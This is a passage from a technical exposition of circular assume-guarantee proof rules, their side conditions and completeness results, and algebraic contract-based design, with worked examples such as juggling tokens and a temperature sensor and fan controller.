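Hypothesis 2b adds the liveness part. H1 requires process 1 to subtract correctly and to eventually subtract if a stays larger than b. Without the second requirement, both processes could stop at once, and the program would never find the divisor. The refined process 1 meets this requirement because, under A1, b doesn't change while a > b, so process 1 eventually makes a fresh copy and subtracts it. Each process relies on the other only to leave a variable unchanged at certain times, whereas the copying processes relied on each other to act in order to guarantee "eventually 1".

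Abadi and Lamport conceded that the method may seem complicated for so small a program, but they expected it to help with systems too complex to verify easily by hand. By 1995 they had applied the Composition Theorem only to toy examples. The Decomposition Theorem had one substantial application, in which Kurshan and Lamport used model checking and logical proof to verify a multiplier circuit. The circuit is built recursively from four multipliers of half its width, and a more general version of the theorem lets the result for one width serve as a hypothesis for the next. Abadi and Lamport thought decomposition would suffice for most practical purposes, because people usually verify one particular system and don't need specifications that hold in every environment.

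## Side conditions and what they leave unprovable

The Composition Theorem makes circular reasoning sound by requiring each guarantee to hold one step longer than the assumption behind it. Verification researchers have found other side conditions that ensure soundness, and these differ in how much work they take to check and how many true conclusions they leave unprovable. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Maier (2003) points out in *A Lattice-Theoretic Framework For Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* that an always-false side condition makes the rule sound but impossible to apply.

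### Assumptions about earlier moments and the present one

Namjoshi and Trefler use an operator called "constrains". A run satisfies "q constrains p" if p holds at every moment for which q has held at all earlier moments. The first moment has no earlier ones, so p must hold there regardless of q. If q and p describe single states, this is the "one step longer" form from the previous section, applied to "always q" and "always p".

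A strict lag of one step is sometimes too demanding. In the previous section, a wire that kept d equal to c at every instant worked safely with a component that copied d into c after a delay. The wire's guarantee depends on what c is now, so a rule that allows assumptions only about the past cannot handle it. Namjoshi and Trefler state a more flexible rule, C1, which they derive from a theorem that Kenneth McMillan published in 1999. It proves that properties g1, …, gn hold at every moment, under an assumption f about the outside world. For each property gi, the verifier chooses:

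- a part of the system to check, which includes component Mi but leaves out at least one other component;
- a set Earlier(i) of properties to assume at all earlier moments, which may include gi itself;
- a set Same(i) of properties to assume at the present moment.

Same(i) may contain only properties that come before gi in an order that the verifier has fixed for the whole proof. The order must be well-founded, which for a finite list of properties means that it has no loops. The verifier then shows, for every i, that the chosen part of the system satisfies this property under f:

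Earlier(i) constrains (Same(i) implies gi).

The soundness proof refines the first-violation argument. Suppose some run violates a property, and consider the first moment this happens. Several properties may fail at that moment, so let gm be a failing property with no other failing property before it in the order. Everything in Earlier(m) held until then, because nothing had failed. Everything in Same(m) holds at that moment, because those properties come before gm and no property before gm fails. The premise for gm therefore implies that gm holds, which contradicts the choice of gm as a failing property.

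For the wire and the delayed component, the verifier puts "c equals 0" before "d equals 0". The delayed component keeps c at 0 as long as d was 0 at all earlier moments, and the wire keeps d at 0 whenever c is 0 at the same moment, so both premises hold. With two instant wires, whichever property comes first would need the other at the same moment, which the order forbids.

Rule C1 is also sound for liveness. The properties gi may be temporal formulas, such as "c will eventually equal 1", which are true or false at each moment of a run. If c stays at 0 forever, this formula is false from the first moment, so a liveness failure also has a first moment. But at the first moment of a run there is no past to make assumptions about. Liveness properties can therefore support one another only through the sets Same(i), which follow the order, and at least one component has to satisfy its property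 without relying on another component's.

Suppose process D guarantees that it will eventually set d to 1 and leave it there, without depending on process C, which repeatedly copies d into c. The verifier first proves D's guarantee without assumptions, then uses it to prove that c will eventually equal 1. The Composition Theorem and Jonsson and Tsay's rule cannot discharge D's guarantee as an assumption of C, because the guarantee is a liveness property.

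### Separate outputs

Other rules depend on which component controls each variable. A Moore machine is a state machine whose outputs depend only on its current state. Its inputs affect only the next state, so it always reacts with a delay. Two Moore machines can run together only if they share no output variables.

Maier describes a circular rule for such machines, in which the guarantees G1 and G2 are also Moore machines. The premises are that M1, running with G2, produces only traces that G1 allows, and that M2, running with G1, produces only traces that G2 allows. The conclusion is that M1 and M2 together produce only traces that G1 and G2 together allow.

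The word "together" in this rule implies a side condition. The two members of each pair (M1 and M2, G1 and G2, M1 and G2, and M2 and G1) must have separate outputs, or their combination does not exist. A verifier can check this by comparing lists of variable names, without exploring any states. Maier notes that rules for Reactive Modules, a formalism that Alur and Henzinger introduced in 1996, also contain an implicit side condition of this kind. The Moore-machine rule uses finite traces, so it covers safety but not liveness.

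The two queues from the previous section show what can happen when such a condition is missing. They pass values by a handshake. The sender on a channel sets the value and flips a signal bit, and the receiver flips an acknowledgement bit. This gives three groups of outputs:

| Party | Outputs it controls |
|---|---|
| Outside world | value and signal on the input channel, acknowledgement on the output channel |
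| First queue | acknowledgement on the input channel, value and signal on the middle channel |
| Second queue | acknowledgement on the middle channel, value and signal on the output channel |

The condition that Abadi and Lamport add to complete the proof is that, in every step, at most one of these groups changes.

Abadi and Lamport classify the condition as an assumption about how a formal model represents reality, so it restricts the hardware less than it may seem to. If two unconnected events happen at the same time, the modeler can list them one after the other. They consider this adequate if the model divides the system's work into small enough steps. Another solution is to rewrite each queue's specification to forbid simultaneous changes on the other queue's outside channel, but an engineer who wants to combine existing specifications without changing them cannot do this.

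### Non-blockingness

In his 2003 dissertation, Maier looked for a single condition from which many of the known rules follow, and called it non-blockingness. For safety properties, two guarantees G1 and G2 block each other, relative to a system, if the system has a finite run that violates both while every shorter prefix of that run satisfies both. The side condition is that no such run exists, so no run first violates both guarantees at the same step.

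Under the rule, a system satisfies both G1 and G2 if it satisfies G1 assuming G2 and G2 assuming G1, and the two guarantees do not block each other relative to the system. The proof is by induction on the length of a run. If every shorter prefix of the run satisfies both guarantees, non-blockingness implies that the run satisfies at least one of them, and the premises then imply that it satisfies the other.

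This side condition never rules out a true conclusion. If the system satisfies both guarantees, none of its runs violates either, so the guarantees cannot block each other. Maier also derived several published rules from his own, including rules for Moore machines and for "one step longer" specifications, replacing several technical induction proofs with one.

However, non-blockingness concerns runs of the whole system. A verifier can check each premise on a single component, because any property M1 satisfies alone also holds when M2 is present. But to check the side condition, the verifier may have to explore the joint states that decomposition was supposed to avoid. Maier proves that no algorithm can decide non-blockingness in general. Even in a very simple setting, such an algorithm could decide whether an arbitrary computable set contains every natural number, which is impossible.

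The condition helps even less with liveness, because a complete infinite run has no shorter complete runs to support an induction. For sets of infinite runs, Maier's definition reduces to requiring that every run of the system satisfy at least one of the two guarantees. For the copying processes, the verifier would have to show that c or d eventually reaches 1 in every run, which is nearly what the verifier set out to prove.

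The examples from the previous section show how each condition prevents a false conclusion:

| | Lamp that no component controls | Two instant wires, "always 0" | Copying processes, "eventually 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule C1 | neither component keeps the lamp green | each wire needs the other's guarantee at the same moment | neither process reaches 1 without the other |
| Separate outputs (Moore machines) | both guarantees restrict the same variable | an instant wire is not a Moore machine | finite traces cannot express the guarantee |
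| Non-blockingness | the first red moment breaks both guarantees | c and d can become 1 at the same moment | the run that stays at 0 violates both guarantees |

### Four tokens

A side condition can also block conclusions that are true. Namjoshi and Trefler show this for rule C1 with two processes that juggle four tokens. M1 has a left hand l1 and a right hand r1, and M2 has l2 and r2. Each variable is true when the hand holds a token. All four hands are full at the start, and at every step all the tokens move at once:

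r2 → l1 → r1 → l2 → r2.

M1 controls its own two hands and can see M2's right hand, r2, from which it receives a token. M2 controls its own two hands and can see M1's right hand, r1. The goal is to prove that both left hands are always full. This is true because every hand receives a token from a hand that was full.

Let g1 be "l1 is full" and g2 be "l2 is full". With two components, rule C1 requires the verifier to check M1 and M2 separately. One of the properties must come first in the order, say g1, so the verifier can assume nothing about the present moment when checking it. The most that the verifier can assume about earlier moments is that both left hands were full. M1 would then have to keep l1 full as long as l1 and l2 have been full so far. It does not, because M1 on its own permits a run that starts like this:

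| | l1 | r1 | l2 | r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state | full | full | full | empty |
| Second state | empty | full | full | empty |

M1 does not control r2, and neither g1 nor g2 specifies that r2 is full. If g2 comes first instead, the same problem arises with M2 and r1. Rule C1 therefore cannot prove this property, even though it is true.

"Both left hands are full" does not imply that they will still be full one step later. Proofs about single programs often have the same problem, where a property may hold at every step but proving it by induction requires proving something stronger. Here, once the verifier adds the facts that r1 and r2 are full, every hand's content follows from the content of another hand one step earlier, and the proof succeeds.

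A verifier can do this within rule C1 by changing the goal to "all four hands are always full". The rule is incomplete because it has no place for properties that help the proof but are not part of the goal.

### Rule C3 and the interface

Namjoshi and Trefler's own rule, C3, adds that place. To prove that M1 ∥ M2 always satisfies g1 and g2 under the assumption f, the verifier chooses auxiliary assertions h1 and h2 and shows:

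1. {f} M1 {(h2 and g2) constrains ((h2 implies g1) and h1)}
2. {f} M2 {(h1 and g1) constrains ((h1 implies g2) and h2)}

The first line means that if h2 and g2 have held at all earlier moments, M1 makes h1 true now, and makes g1 true now if h2 is true now. The second line is the same with the two components swapped.

The soundness proof proceeds moment by moment along the run. If all four properties have held so far, h1 and h2 follow from the two lines at the present moment. The first line then gives g1 from h2, and the second gives g2 from h1. Within each moment, the proof thus establishes the auxiliary assertions before the goals, much as rule C1 ranks its properties.

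In the juggling example, h1 is "r1 is full" and h2 is "r2 is full". Suppose r2 and l2 have been full at all earlier moments. Then l1 is full now, because it started full and has received a token from r2 at every step since. The hand r1 is full because it receives its tokens from l1. This proves the first line, and the second follows the same way.

If h1 and h2 are both "true", C3 becomes a case of C1, so engineers can keep their existing proofs. Namjoshi and Trefler mention McMillan's 1998 verification of Tomasulo's algorithm, which processors use to execute instructions out of order. They also extend C3 to any number of components, with one auxiliary assertion for each.

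Rule C3 is complete in the sense that suitable auxiliary assertions exist whenever the conclusion is true. If f mentions only variables in the interface, meaning those that both components share, then the assertions can also be limited to those variables. In the juggling example, the interface variables are r1 and r2, while l1 and l2 are private.

The interface is enough because erasing M2's private variables from all the runs it permits under f leaves every history of M2 that M1 can observe. Let h2 be the assertion that the run matches one of these histories. M1 cannot read the erased variables and g1 does not mention them, so they cannot affect the check of M1. The assertion h1 is defined in the same way for M1. The proof in the paper gives each assertion the form "this is true now or was true at some earlier moment", so that it stays true once it becomes true.

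This makes precise the common view that components are easier to check when little passes between them. But it does not make the assertions short or easy to find. Those in the completeness proof describe everything a component can do at its interface, which may be nearly as complicated as the component itself. The juggling proof needed only the assertion that two hands are full. Namjoshi and Trefler say that a well-designed program should have a narrow interface with a simple description, and that compositional checking is easier only if someone has that description or can easily derive it.

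Erasing private variables also requires a logic that can express "there are some values of the private variables such that …", which ordinary linear temporal logic cannot do directly. Namjoshi and Trefler give a second completeness proof that stays within the ordinary logic, but its auxiliary assertion describes M1 in full, including its private variables, so it is no longer restricted to the interface.

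### A liveness gap in the Decomposition Theorem

Abadi and Lamport's Decomposition Theorem lets the verifier choose assumptions freely, but Namjoshi and Trefler found a true statement that it cannot prove. One process copies y into x at every step. The other sets y to true infinitely often and may clear it in between. The high-level descriptions to be proved, that x is true infinitely often and that y is true infinitely often, both hold.

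The theorem requires each process's assumption to follow from the safety parts of the high-level descriptions. No finite run can violate an "infinitely often" property, so both safety parts are "true", and the only assumption that follows from them is "true". The copying process would therefore have to make x true infinitely often whatever y does, which is impossible if y stays false. With C3, the verifier can use "y is true infinitely often" as an auxiliary assertion, and the proof succeeds.

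This system has no circular dependence. The process that controls y does not depend on its neighbour, so the non-circular rule would be enough. The restriction to safety assumptions, which the theorem requires for circular cases, blocks the proof.

Abadi and Lamport said that their Decomposition Theorem is complete and that this result "is of no significance". Their claim is compatible with Namjoshi and Trefler's counterexamples because it lets the verifier regroup the components, whereas Namjoshi and Trefler keep the two processes apart. A verifier who treats the whole low-level system as a single component can choose the assumption "true", and the theorem's hypotheses then amount to the original question. Abadi and Lamport consider a decomposition rule useful only when each process implements its high-level description under a simple assumption, and they designed the theorem for those cases.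 Namjoshi and Trefler reply, in effect, that such small counterexamples suggest verifiers will encounter this incompleteness in practice. Neither paper reports how often that happens.

### Maier's impossibility theorem

Rule C3 gets its completeness from auxiliary assertions that somebody has to find. A cleverer side condition might seem to make them unnecessary. Maier proved that it cannot, as long as the verifier looks at only one component at a time. His theorem depends on these definitions:

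- A rule is circular if its premises alone do not imply its conclusion, so that it needs a side condition to be sound.
- A rule is compositional if no premise mentions the combination M1 ∥ M2, and if its side condition is a logical combination of finitely many conditions, each involving M1 or M2 but not both. These conditions may also mention the properties in the rule.
- A rule is complete if its side condition is true whenever its premises and its conclusion are all true.

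The theorem also uses forks. A fork is a set with one special member x, such that any two different members have exactly x in common. For sets of runs, "in common" means the runs that both members permit. By the theorem, if the systems and properties under consideration contain a fork with infinitely many members, then no compositional circular assume-guarantee rule is both sound and complete. This covers the usual models of verification, because sets of runs contain such forks whenever a system has at least two different states.

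A lamp example illustrates the proof. Let component X0 permit only the run in which the lamp is always green. For every n ≥ 1, let Xn permit that run and one other, in which the lamp is green for n moments and then red forever. Any two different components share only the always-green run, so the family forms an infinite fork.

Now choose M1 and M2 from the family, and let both guarantees be "the lamp is always green". Each premise says that a component keeps the lamp green assuming that the lamp is green, which is trivially true. Whether the conclusion is true depends on the pair:

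| M1 | M2 | Runs that both permit | Is the lamp always green? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X3 | X5 | always green | yes |
| X5 | X3 | always green | yes |
| X3 | X3 | always green, or red after 3 moments | no |
| X5 | X5 | always green, or red after 5 moments | no |

A sound and complete side condition must be true for every pair of different components and false for every Xn paired with itself, where n ≥ 1. It must therefore detect whether M1 and M2 are the same.

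The truth of a compositional side condition depends only on the answers to a fixed number of yes-or-no questions about M1 and a fixed number about M2. Suppose there are ten questions about M1. Ten answers can form 2^10 = 1,024 patterns, so at least two of the 1,025 components X0 to X1024 produce the same pattern. Call them Xi and Xj, where j is not 0. The side condition then has the same truth value for the pair (Xi, Xj) as for the pair (Xj, Xj), although it should be true for the first and false for the second.

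This argument holds even if each question requires unlimited computation about a single component. The obstacle is that the rule fixes the number of questions in advance, while the family of components is infinite.

Maier applies the theorem to the Moore-machine rule and to a simple rule that uses the "constrains" operator. Both are sound and compositional, so both must be incomplete. For the Moore-machine rule, suppose M1 controls the lamp and keeps it green, and a verifier gives both components the guarantee "the lamp is always green". Both premises and the conclusion would be true, but the rule does not apply because the two guarantees restrict the same output.

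### Two meanings of "complete"

Rule C3 is sound, and the verifier checks each component separately. The rule is also complete by Namjoshi and Trefler's definition. This does not contradict Maier's theorem, because their definition and his describe different situations.

In Maier's definition, the verifier starts from premises known to be true, and a rule is complete if it allows the conclusion to be drawn whenever the conclusion is also true. His dissertation calls this forward completeness. In Namjoshi and Trefler's definition, which Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu also use, the verifier starts from the conclusion, and a rule is complete if every true conclusion can be proved with some choice of auxiliary assertions. Maier calls this backward completeness.

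If a rule has no auxiliary assertions, the verifier has nothing to choose, so backward completeness implies forward completeness. Maier's theorem rules out forward completeness for sound compositional circular rules. He infers that any such rule that is complete in Namjoshi and Trefler's sense must use auxiliary assertions, as C3 does.

The lamp shows what the assertions contribute. Let M1 be X3 and M2 be X5, and choose:

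- h1: the lamp is green now, or exactly 3 moments have passed;
- h2: the lamp is green now, or exactly 5 moments have passed.

Suppose the lamp has been green so far. M1 can turn it red only after 3 moments, so h1 holds. If h2 holds too, the lamp cannot be red, because 3 is not 5. This proves the premise of C3 for M1, and the premise for M2 follows the same way. The assertions contain the numbers 3 and 5, and a different pair of components would need different numbers. No fixed list of questions can supply these numbers for the whole family, but a verifier studying one pair can write them down.

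According to Maier, verifiers who use incomplete compositional rules work with a simpler system but face a more complicated search for a proof. The alternative is to give up compositionality, as his rule based on non-blockingness does. He thought the incomplete rules suited automatic model checkers, which suffer most from state explosion, and noted that engineers can offset some of the incompleteness by annotating their code. For proofs done largely by hand, he saw no reason to restrict circular reasoning so severely, but in 2003 he knew of no data on the practical use of complete circular rules.

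### Is circular reasoning ever necessary?

Every proof that uses C3 can also be written without circularity. Namjoshi and Trefler translate such proofs directly into the non-circular rule. For the rule's auxiliary assertion h, they use f together with the property that C3 requires of M1.

In the juggling example, h is the property that, as long as r2 and l2 have been full at all earlier moments, r1 is full now, and l1 is full now if r2 is. M1 satisfies h without any assumption about M2, because the dependence on M2 is now part of the guarantee. M2's check then assumes h and shows that both left hands are always full. The dependence between the checks is no longer circular, so the verifier can finish M1's check before starting M2's. The induction over moments remains, but it now happens inside M2's check, where M1's conditional guarantee and M2's own behaviour each establish what the other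 depends on.

Namjoshi and Trefler also translate in the other direction. Given a non-circular proof that uses an assertion h to establish g, they set h1 to "h is true now or was true earlier", g2 to the same statement about g, and both h2 and g1 to "true". Both premises of C3 then follow from the non-circular proof. They conclude that the notion of circularity is "a somewhat weak one".

The translations hold for linear temporal logic and for systems whose joint runs are exactly the runs that all components permit. In that setting, circular rules prove nothing that non-circular rules cannot. For example, C3 cannot justify the copying processes' dependence on each other for "eventually 1", because no non-circular proof can.

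The translations do not show that the two kinds of proof take equal effort. M2's check in the circular proof has to establish only M2's own guarantee and auxiliary assertion, while in the translated proof it has to establish the whole goal, under an assumption that is itself a conditional statement about the entire run. Maier cites work by Kupferman and Vardi on how such assumptions can increase checking time. Checking a component against a guarantee alone may take only polynomial time, but adding a temporal assumption can bring back the exponential growth that decomposition was meant to avoid. Kupferman and Vardi call this the assumption-explosion problem.

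Circular rules also suit the design of many concurrent systems, which often consist of many similar parts. Maier cites several case studies in which circular reasoning was the natural way to use that symmetry. A non-circular proof has to impose an order on the parts that the design does not have. The practical case for circular rules is that they can make assertions easier to write and checks smaller.

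## Contracts that can be refined and combined

The proof rules described so far start from components that are already specified or built. A carmaker has to divide up the work earlier, when most parts are only planned. Each supplier needs to know what its part must do and what it may assume, and the carmaker wants some assurance that the parts will work together. In contract-based design, the carmaker therefore writes a contract for each part and checks that the contracts together yield the required system. The suppliers then build the parts.

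Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, motivate this approach with industry figures from 2008. In system integration, testing and verification, 63% of tasks in the automotive sector and 67% in medical devices ran late. Better specifications would solve only part of the problem, since project management and planning caused automotive delays more often (54%) than integration did (42%). According to the paper, a recurrent reason for rework between companies is that the buyer's specification leaves out some assumptions about the conditions of use, such as how often neighbouring parts fail or which resources they share.

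### A contract as a pair of sets

*Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines contracts over a set of behaviours. A behaviour is one possible history of all the variables in the system, like the runs in earlier sections. A property is a set of behaviours, and a component is the set of behaviours it can exhibit. When two components run together, only the behaviours that both permit can occur, so composing components means intersecting their sets.

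A contract is a pair (A, G) of properties, the assumption and the guarantee. A component E is a legal environment if all its behaviours lie in A. A component M is an implementation if, for every legal environment E, the behaviours of M and E together lie in G. The largest legal environment is A itself, so checking that M ∩ A lies in G is enough. This is the same condition as the triple {A} M {G}.

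A small cooling system can illustrate all the operations. Let x be the true temperature of a machine in degrees, y the reading of a sensor, and z the power in watts that a controller sends to a fan. For simplicity, we leave out time, so a behaviour is a single combination of values for x, y and z.

| Contract | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0 ≤ x ≤ 50 | y is within 2 of x |
| Controller | −2 ≤ y ≤ 52 | y + 2 ≤ z ≤ y + 6 |
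| Whole system | 0 ≤ x ≤ 50 | x ≤ z ≤ x + 8 |

Different pairs (A, G) can describe the same obligations. The sensor may report anything when x is 70, so adding all behaviours with x = 70 to its guarantee does not change its obligations. Adding every behaviour outside the assumption gives the saturated form (A, G ∪ ¬A), where ¬A is the set of those behaviours. The sensor's saturated guarantee is "y is within 2 of x, or x is outside the range from 0 to 50". A component implements a saturated contract exactly when all its behaviours are in the guarantee. The formulas below apply to saturated contracts.

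### Refinement

A contract (A2, G2) refines (A1, G1) if A1 ⊆ A2 and G2 ⊆ G1, meaning that it assumes no more and guarantees no less. Every implementation of (A2, G2) then also implements (A1, G1), and every legal environment for (A1, G1) is also legal for (A2, G2). A buyer can therefore accept a part built to (A2, G2) in place of one built to (A1, G1) without requiring anything new from the neighbouring parts.

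Suppose a supplier offers a sensor that works from −20 to 80 degrees. It is accurate to within 2 degrees when x is between 0 and 50, and to within 5 degrees elsewhere. This sensor is an acceptable replacement, but a direct comparison of the guarantees fails because the new one allows x = 70 and y = 74, while the old one, "y is within 2 of x", does not. After saturation, the old guarantee allows any reading at 70 degrees, so the comparison succeeds.

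Some engineering languages have a relation that resembles refinement but isn't the same. Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026) point out in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* that in the modeling language SysML v2, a specialized version of a requirement may add assumptions. It may then cover fewer environments than the original, so a part that meets it can fail in an environment that the original covers.

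### Composition

Composing two contracts should give the contract of the assembled pair. Incer and colleagues define the composite as the strictest contract that meets three conditions, which go back to Abadi and Lamport's Composition Principle:

1. Any implementations M1 and M2 of the two contracts together implement the composite.
2. M1, combined with any legal environment of the composite, is a legal environment for the second contract.
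3. M2, combined with any legal environment of the composite, is a legal environment for the first contract.

From these conditions follows a formula for saturated contracts:

- assumption: (A1 ∩ A2) ∪ ¬(G1 ∩ G2)
- guarantee: G1 ∩ G2

The first part of the assumption requires the outside world to satisfy both components' assumptions. The second part relaxes this requirement for behaviours that break a component's guarantee. These behaviours cannot occur if both components are correct, so the composite doesn't need an assumption to exclude them.

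In the cooling system, the controller assumes that y lies between −2 and 52, but the outside world controls only x. For any behaviour with x between 0 and 50, both assumptions hold if y lies between −2 and 52. Otherwise, y is more than 2 away from x, which breaks the sensor's guarantee, so the second part of the formula covers the behaviour. The composite's assumption therefore includes every behaviour with x between 0 and 50, with no condition on y, because the sensor's guarantee discharges the controller's assumption.

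The composite also provides the system's guarantee. When x is in range, y is within 2 of x, so x ≤ y + 2 ≤ z ≤ y + 6 ≤ x + 8. The composite therefore refines the system contract, and we have shown this before building a sensor or a controller.

The same formula works for any finite number of contracts, with intersections over all of them, and the order of composition does not matter. Composition also preserves refinement, so if a supplier works to a stricter contract than the one it received, the new composite refines the old one. A carmaker can therefore check the composite against the system contract once and then let the suppliers work separately, which Benveniste and colleagues call independent development.

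### Conjunction, for several views of one part

Composition combines contracts for different components. Sometimes different teams write contracts for the same component, such as one about its function and one about its energy use. The conjunction of the two contracts has the assumption A1 ∪ A2 and the guarantee G1 ∩ G2, and it is the weakest contract that refines both.

Suppose an energy team adds a controller contract requiring z to be at most 35 whenever y is at most 30. The conjunction then assumes only that y is at most 52. When y is 45, only the original contract applies, and the controller may choose z between 47 and 51. When y is 30, both apply, and z must lie between 32 and 35. When y is −10, only the energy limit applies. The conjunction takes the union of the assumptions because the controller must meet each contract in every situation that contract covers.

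Incer and colleagues also define merging, which requires a component to meet both guarantees when both assumptions hold and requires nothing otherwise. The merged controller contract would cover only readings between −2 and 30, so it would permit any fan power at a reading of 45. Merging fits cases where one team's guarantee makes sense only under the other team's assumption.

Conjunction also lets teams analyse the complete system from one viewpoint. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) considers two components, each with a functional contract and a timing contract. A timing team can compose just the two timing contracts, and the result holds for the assembled system. It may be weaker than the full composite because it leaves out any timing information in the functional contracts.

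Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, proved the correctness of refinement and conjunction in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Union and intersection are easy to confuse in these definitions. The paper's informal overview swaps them in the conjunction formula, although the definition in the Coq code is correct.

### The quotient, for a missing part

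A designer often has a system contract C = (A, G) and an existing component with contract C1 = (A1, G1), and needs to know what the missing component has to do. The quotient C/C1 is the weakest contract whose composition with C1 refines C. Every contract that would complete the system refines the quotient, and every contract that refines the quotient completes the system. The supplier of the missing part therefore gets as much freedom as possible. Benveniste and colleagues describe the quotient as a "minimal patch" to an existing design, but in 2018 they still wrote that nobody knew a quotient for contracts of this kind. Incer Romeo and three co-authors published the formula that same year:

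- assumption: A ∩ G1
- guarantee: (G ∩ A1) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G1)

The missing component may rely on the system's assumption and the existing component's guarantee. It must provide the system's guarantee and ensure that the existing component's assumption holds. Hand-written requirements tend to omit the second obligation.

Suppose the sensor's maker adds an assumption. The sensor is accurate only if the fan uses at most 55 watts, because a stronger fan causes electrical interference. The quotient for the missing controller then has this unsaturated form:

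- assumption: x is between 0 and 50, and either y is within 2 of x or z is above 55
- guarantee: x ≤ z ≤ x + 8, and z is at most 55

The words "or z is above 55" come from the sensor's saturated guarantee. They keep the quotient's assumption true even when the controller disturbs the sensor by sending more than 55 watts. The quotient's guarantee then fails, so the controller violates the quotient contract.

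The controller cannot see x, so its supplier needs a requirement that mentions only y and z. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) describes the general step. Given a requirement, a context and a variable to remove, one looks for a condition without that variable which implies the requirement in that context. Here the context is that y is within 2 of x. The resulting requirement has two parts:

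- z is at most 55 for every reading;
- if y is between −2 and 52, then y + 2 ≤ z ≤ y + 6.

At a reading of 52, this leaves the controller a range of 54 to 55 watts. The algorithms in *Pacti* (2023) automate such calculations for contracts that, like these, consist of linear inequalities.

One controller always sends y + 4 watts, and another does the same but never exceeds 55. In a test with a perfect simulated sensor, y equals x and never exceeds 50, so both controllers send at most 54 watts and behave identically. With the real sensor, y can be 52 when x is 50. The first controller then sends 56 watts, and the sensor no longer has to be accurate. If the sensor reports 60, the controller sends 64 watts, although the system's limit at this temperature is 58. The second controller prevents this by sending only 55 watts when y is 52.

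Damera and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A requirement that states only the mission is unsound if the new component can behave in a way that breaks its neighbours' assumptions and so makes the mission fail. They also show that some implementations of such a requirement would break the system but pass every test that sound implementations pass, as long as the tests use ideal stand-ins for the neighbours. Their example is a simulated warehouse robot that must stay 0.40 m away from a worker and whose controller is written by a language model. The robot's perception, localization and drive all assume that the controller limits how fast the robot turns. These limits appear in the quotient but not in a description of the mission.

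The quotient gives the weakest requirement on a missing part, but refining it into something buildable can take an engineer's knowledge. In one of Incer Romeo's examples, a car has to follow another at a distance within permitted limits. The driver chooses a target distance, and the existing controller keeps the actual distance within some tolerance of it. The quotient describes the distance between the cars, which no add-on part controls directly, so Incer Romeo refines it by hand to require a tolerance smaller than the gap between the target and the nearer limit. With a target of 30 metres and limits of 25 and 40, for example, the tolerance must be below 5 metres. The tolerance depends on how good the car's information is about the other car's speed and position, so the missing part could be a network that delivers this information quickly enough.

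### Contracts that nobody can use

Benveniste and colleagues call a contract consistent if it has an implementation and compatible if it has a legal environment. In the set-based theory, the empty set satisfies every property, so these definitions consider only non-empty components.

Suppose someone swaps the limits in the sensor's assumption and writes "x is at least 50 and at most 0". No temperature satisfies this, so M ∩ A is empty for every component M. Every component therefore implements the contract vacuously, including a sensor that always reports 0. The contract is consistent but not compatible. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) identifies the pair with assumption "false" and guarantee "true" as the top of the refinement order, so every contract refines it.

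Checking the sensor alone would not reveal the mistake, but composing its faulty contract with the controller's does. The composite's assumption shrinks to ¬G2, where G2 is the controller's saturated guarantee, so it contains only behaviours that a correct controller never produces. The composite doesn't refine the system contract, so the carmaker finds the error. Testing whether the assumption is possible would also have worked here, but it would miss an assumption such as "x is below −200", which is possible in principle but useless for this machine.

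Two sensible contracts can also form a useless pair. Suppose the controller expects Fahrenheit readings and assumes that y is at least 60, while the sensor reports Celsius readings of at most 52. The formula still gives a non-empty assumption for the composite, but every behaviour in that assumption breaks at least one of the two guarantees, so correct components never produce any of these behaviours. For example, x = 20 and y = 65 satisfies both components' assumptions but breaks the sensor's guarantee. A designer should therefore check that some behaviour satisfies both the composite's assumption and its guarantee, since none does for this pair.

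Even consistency does not show that anyone can build the component. If the energy team had limited z to 30 watts for readings up to 30, the conjunction would require z to be both at least 32 and at most 30 when y is 30. It would still count as consistent because y = 20 and z = 24 satisfy every requirement, but a controller can't choose its readings. The algebra treats a component as a set of behaviours and does not record which variables it controls or what information it has at each moment. Abadi and Lamport's game between system and environment does account for this.

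Damera and colleagues encounter the same gap in a requirement about timing. Their robot must limit how fast it turns during the two seconds before a stop, so its controller seems to need to know in advance when it will stop. Their controller avoids this by always turning slowly enough to meet the limit. This controller shows that the requirement is realizable, which the contract formulas could not show.

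### When each contract relies on the other

The sensor, which assumes a weak fan, and the original controller, which assumes a reading between −2 and 52, depend on each other. When x = 50, y = 60 and z = 64, the sensor's assumption fails because z is above 55, and the controller's fails because y is above 52. Neither contract then requires anything of its component, so both are satisfied even though the fan uses too much power.

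The general case has two contracts, (g2, g1) and (g1, g2), where each component assumes what the other guarantees. The composition formula gives the following result:

1. The saturated guarantees are g1 ∪ ¬g2 and g2 ∪ ¬g1.
2. The first excludes behaviours with g2 but not g1, and the second excludes behaviours with g1 but not g2. Their intersection therefore contains the behaviours in which both properties hold or neither does.
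3. The composite's assumption is (g1 ∩ g2) ∪ ¬(both or neither). It contains the behaviours in which both hold and those in which exactly one holds, so it amounts to "at least one holds".

The composite contract is thus ("at least one", "both or neither"). *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* gives a version of the composition formula that doesn't require saturation and produces the same result.

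The assumption can't be weaker because of the three conditions that define composition. Each contract allows an implementation that does anything once the contract's own assumption has failed, so two such components can together produce a behaviour in which neither property holds. If the outside world also permits that behaviour, neither component has the environment it needs.

The designer probably wanted a contract with no assumption that guarantees both properties. The composite does not refine that contract, since it assumes more and guarantees less. For the two processes that copy each other's variables, the composite's guarantee of "both or neither" is too weak if the properties are "c always equals 0" and "d always equals 0", because both are always true. But if the properties are "c eventually equals 1" and "d eventually equals 1", neither has to hold, so "both or neither" is right.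 The formula uses only sets of complete behaviours, so it must give the same result in both cases.

The designer can use the induction on steps that proves the first case within the algebra, but has to write it into the guarantees. One component then guarantees that g1 holds at least one step longer than g2, the other guarantees that g2 holds at least one step longer than g1, and neither has an assumption. The composite guarantee is the intersection of the two, which for safety properties implies both g1 and g2. The cooling system has a simpler solution, because the requirement computed from the quotient limits z to 55 for every reading. The controller therefore satisfies the sensor's assumption without relying on the sensor.

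### Meyer's contracts and interface automata

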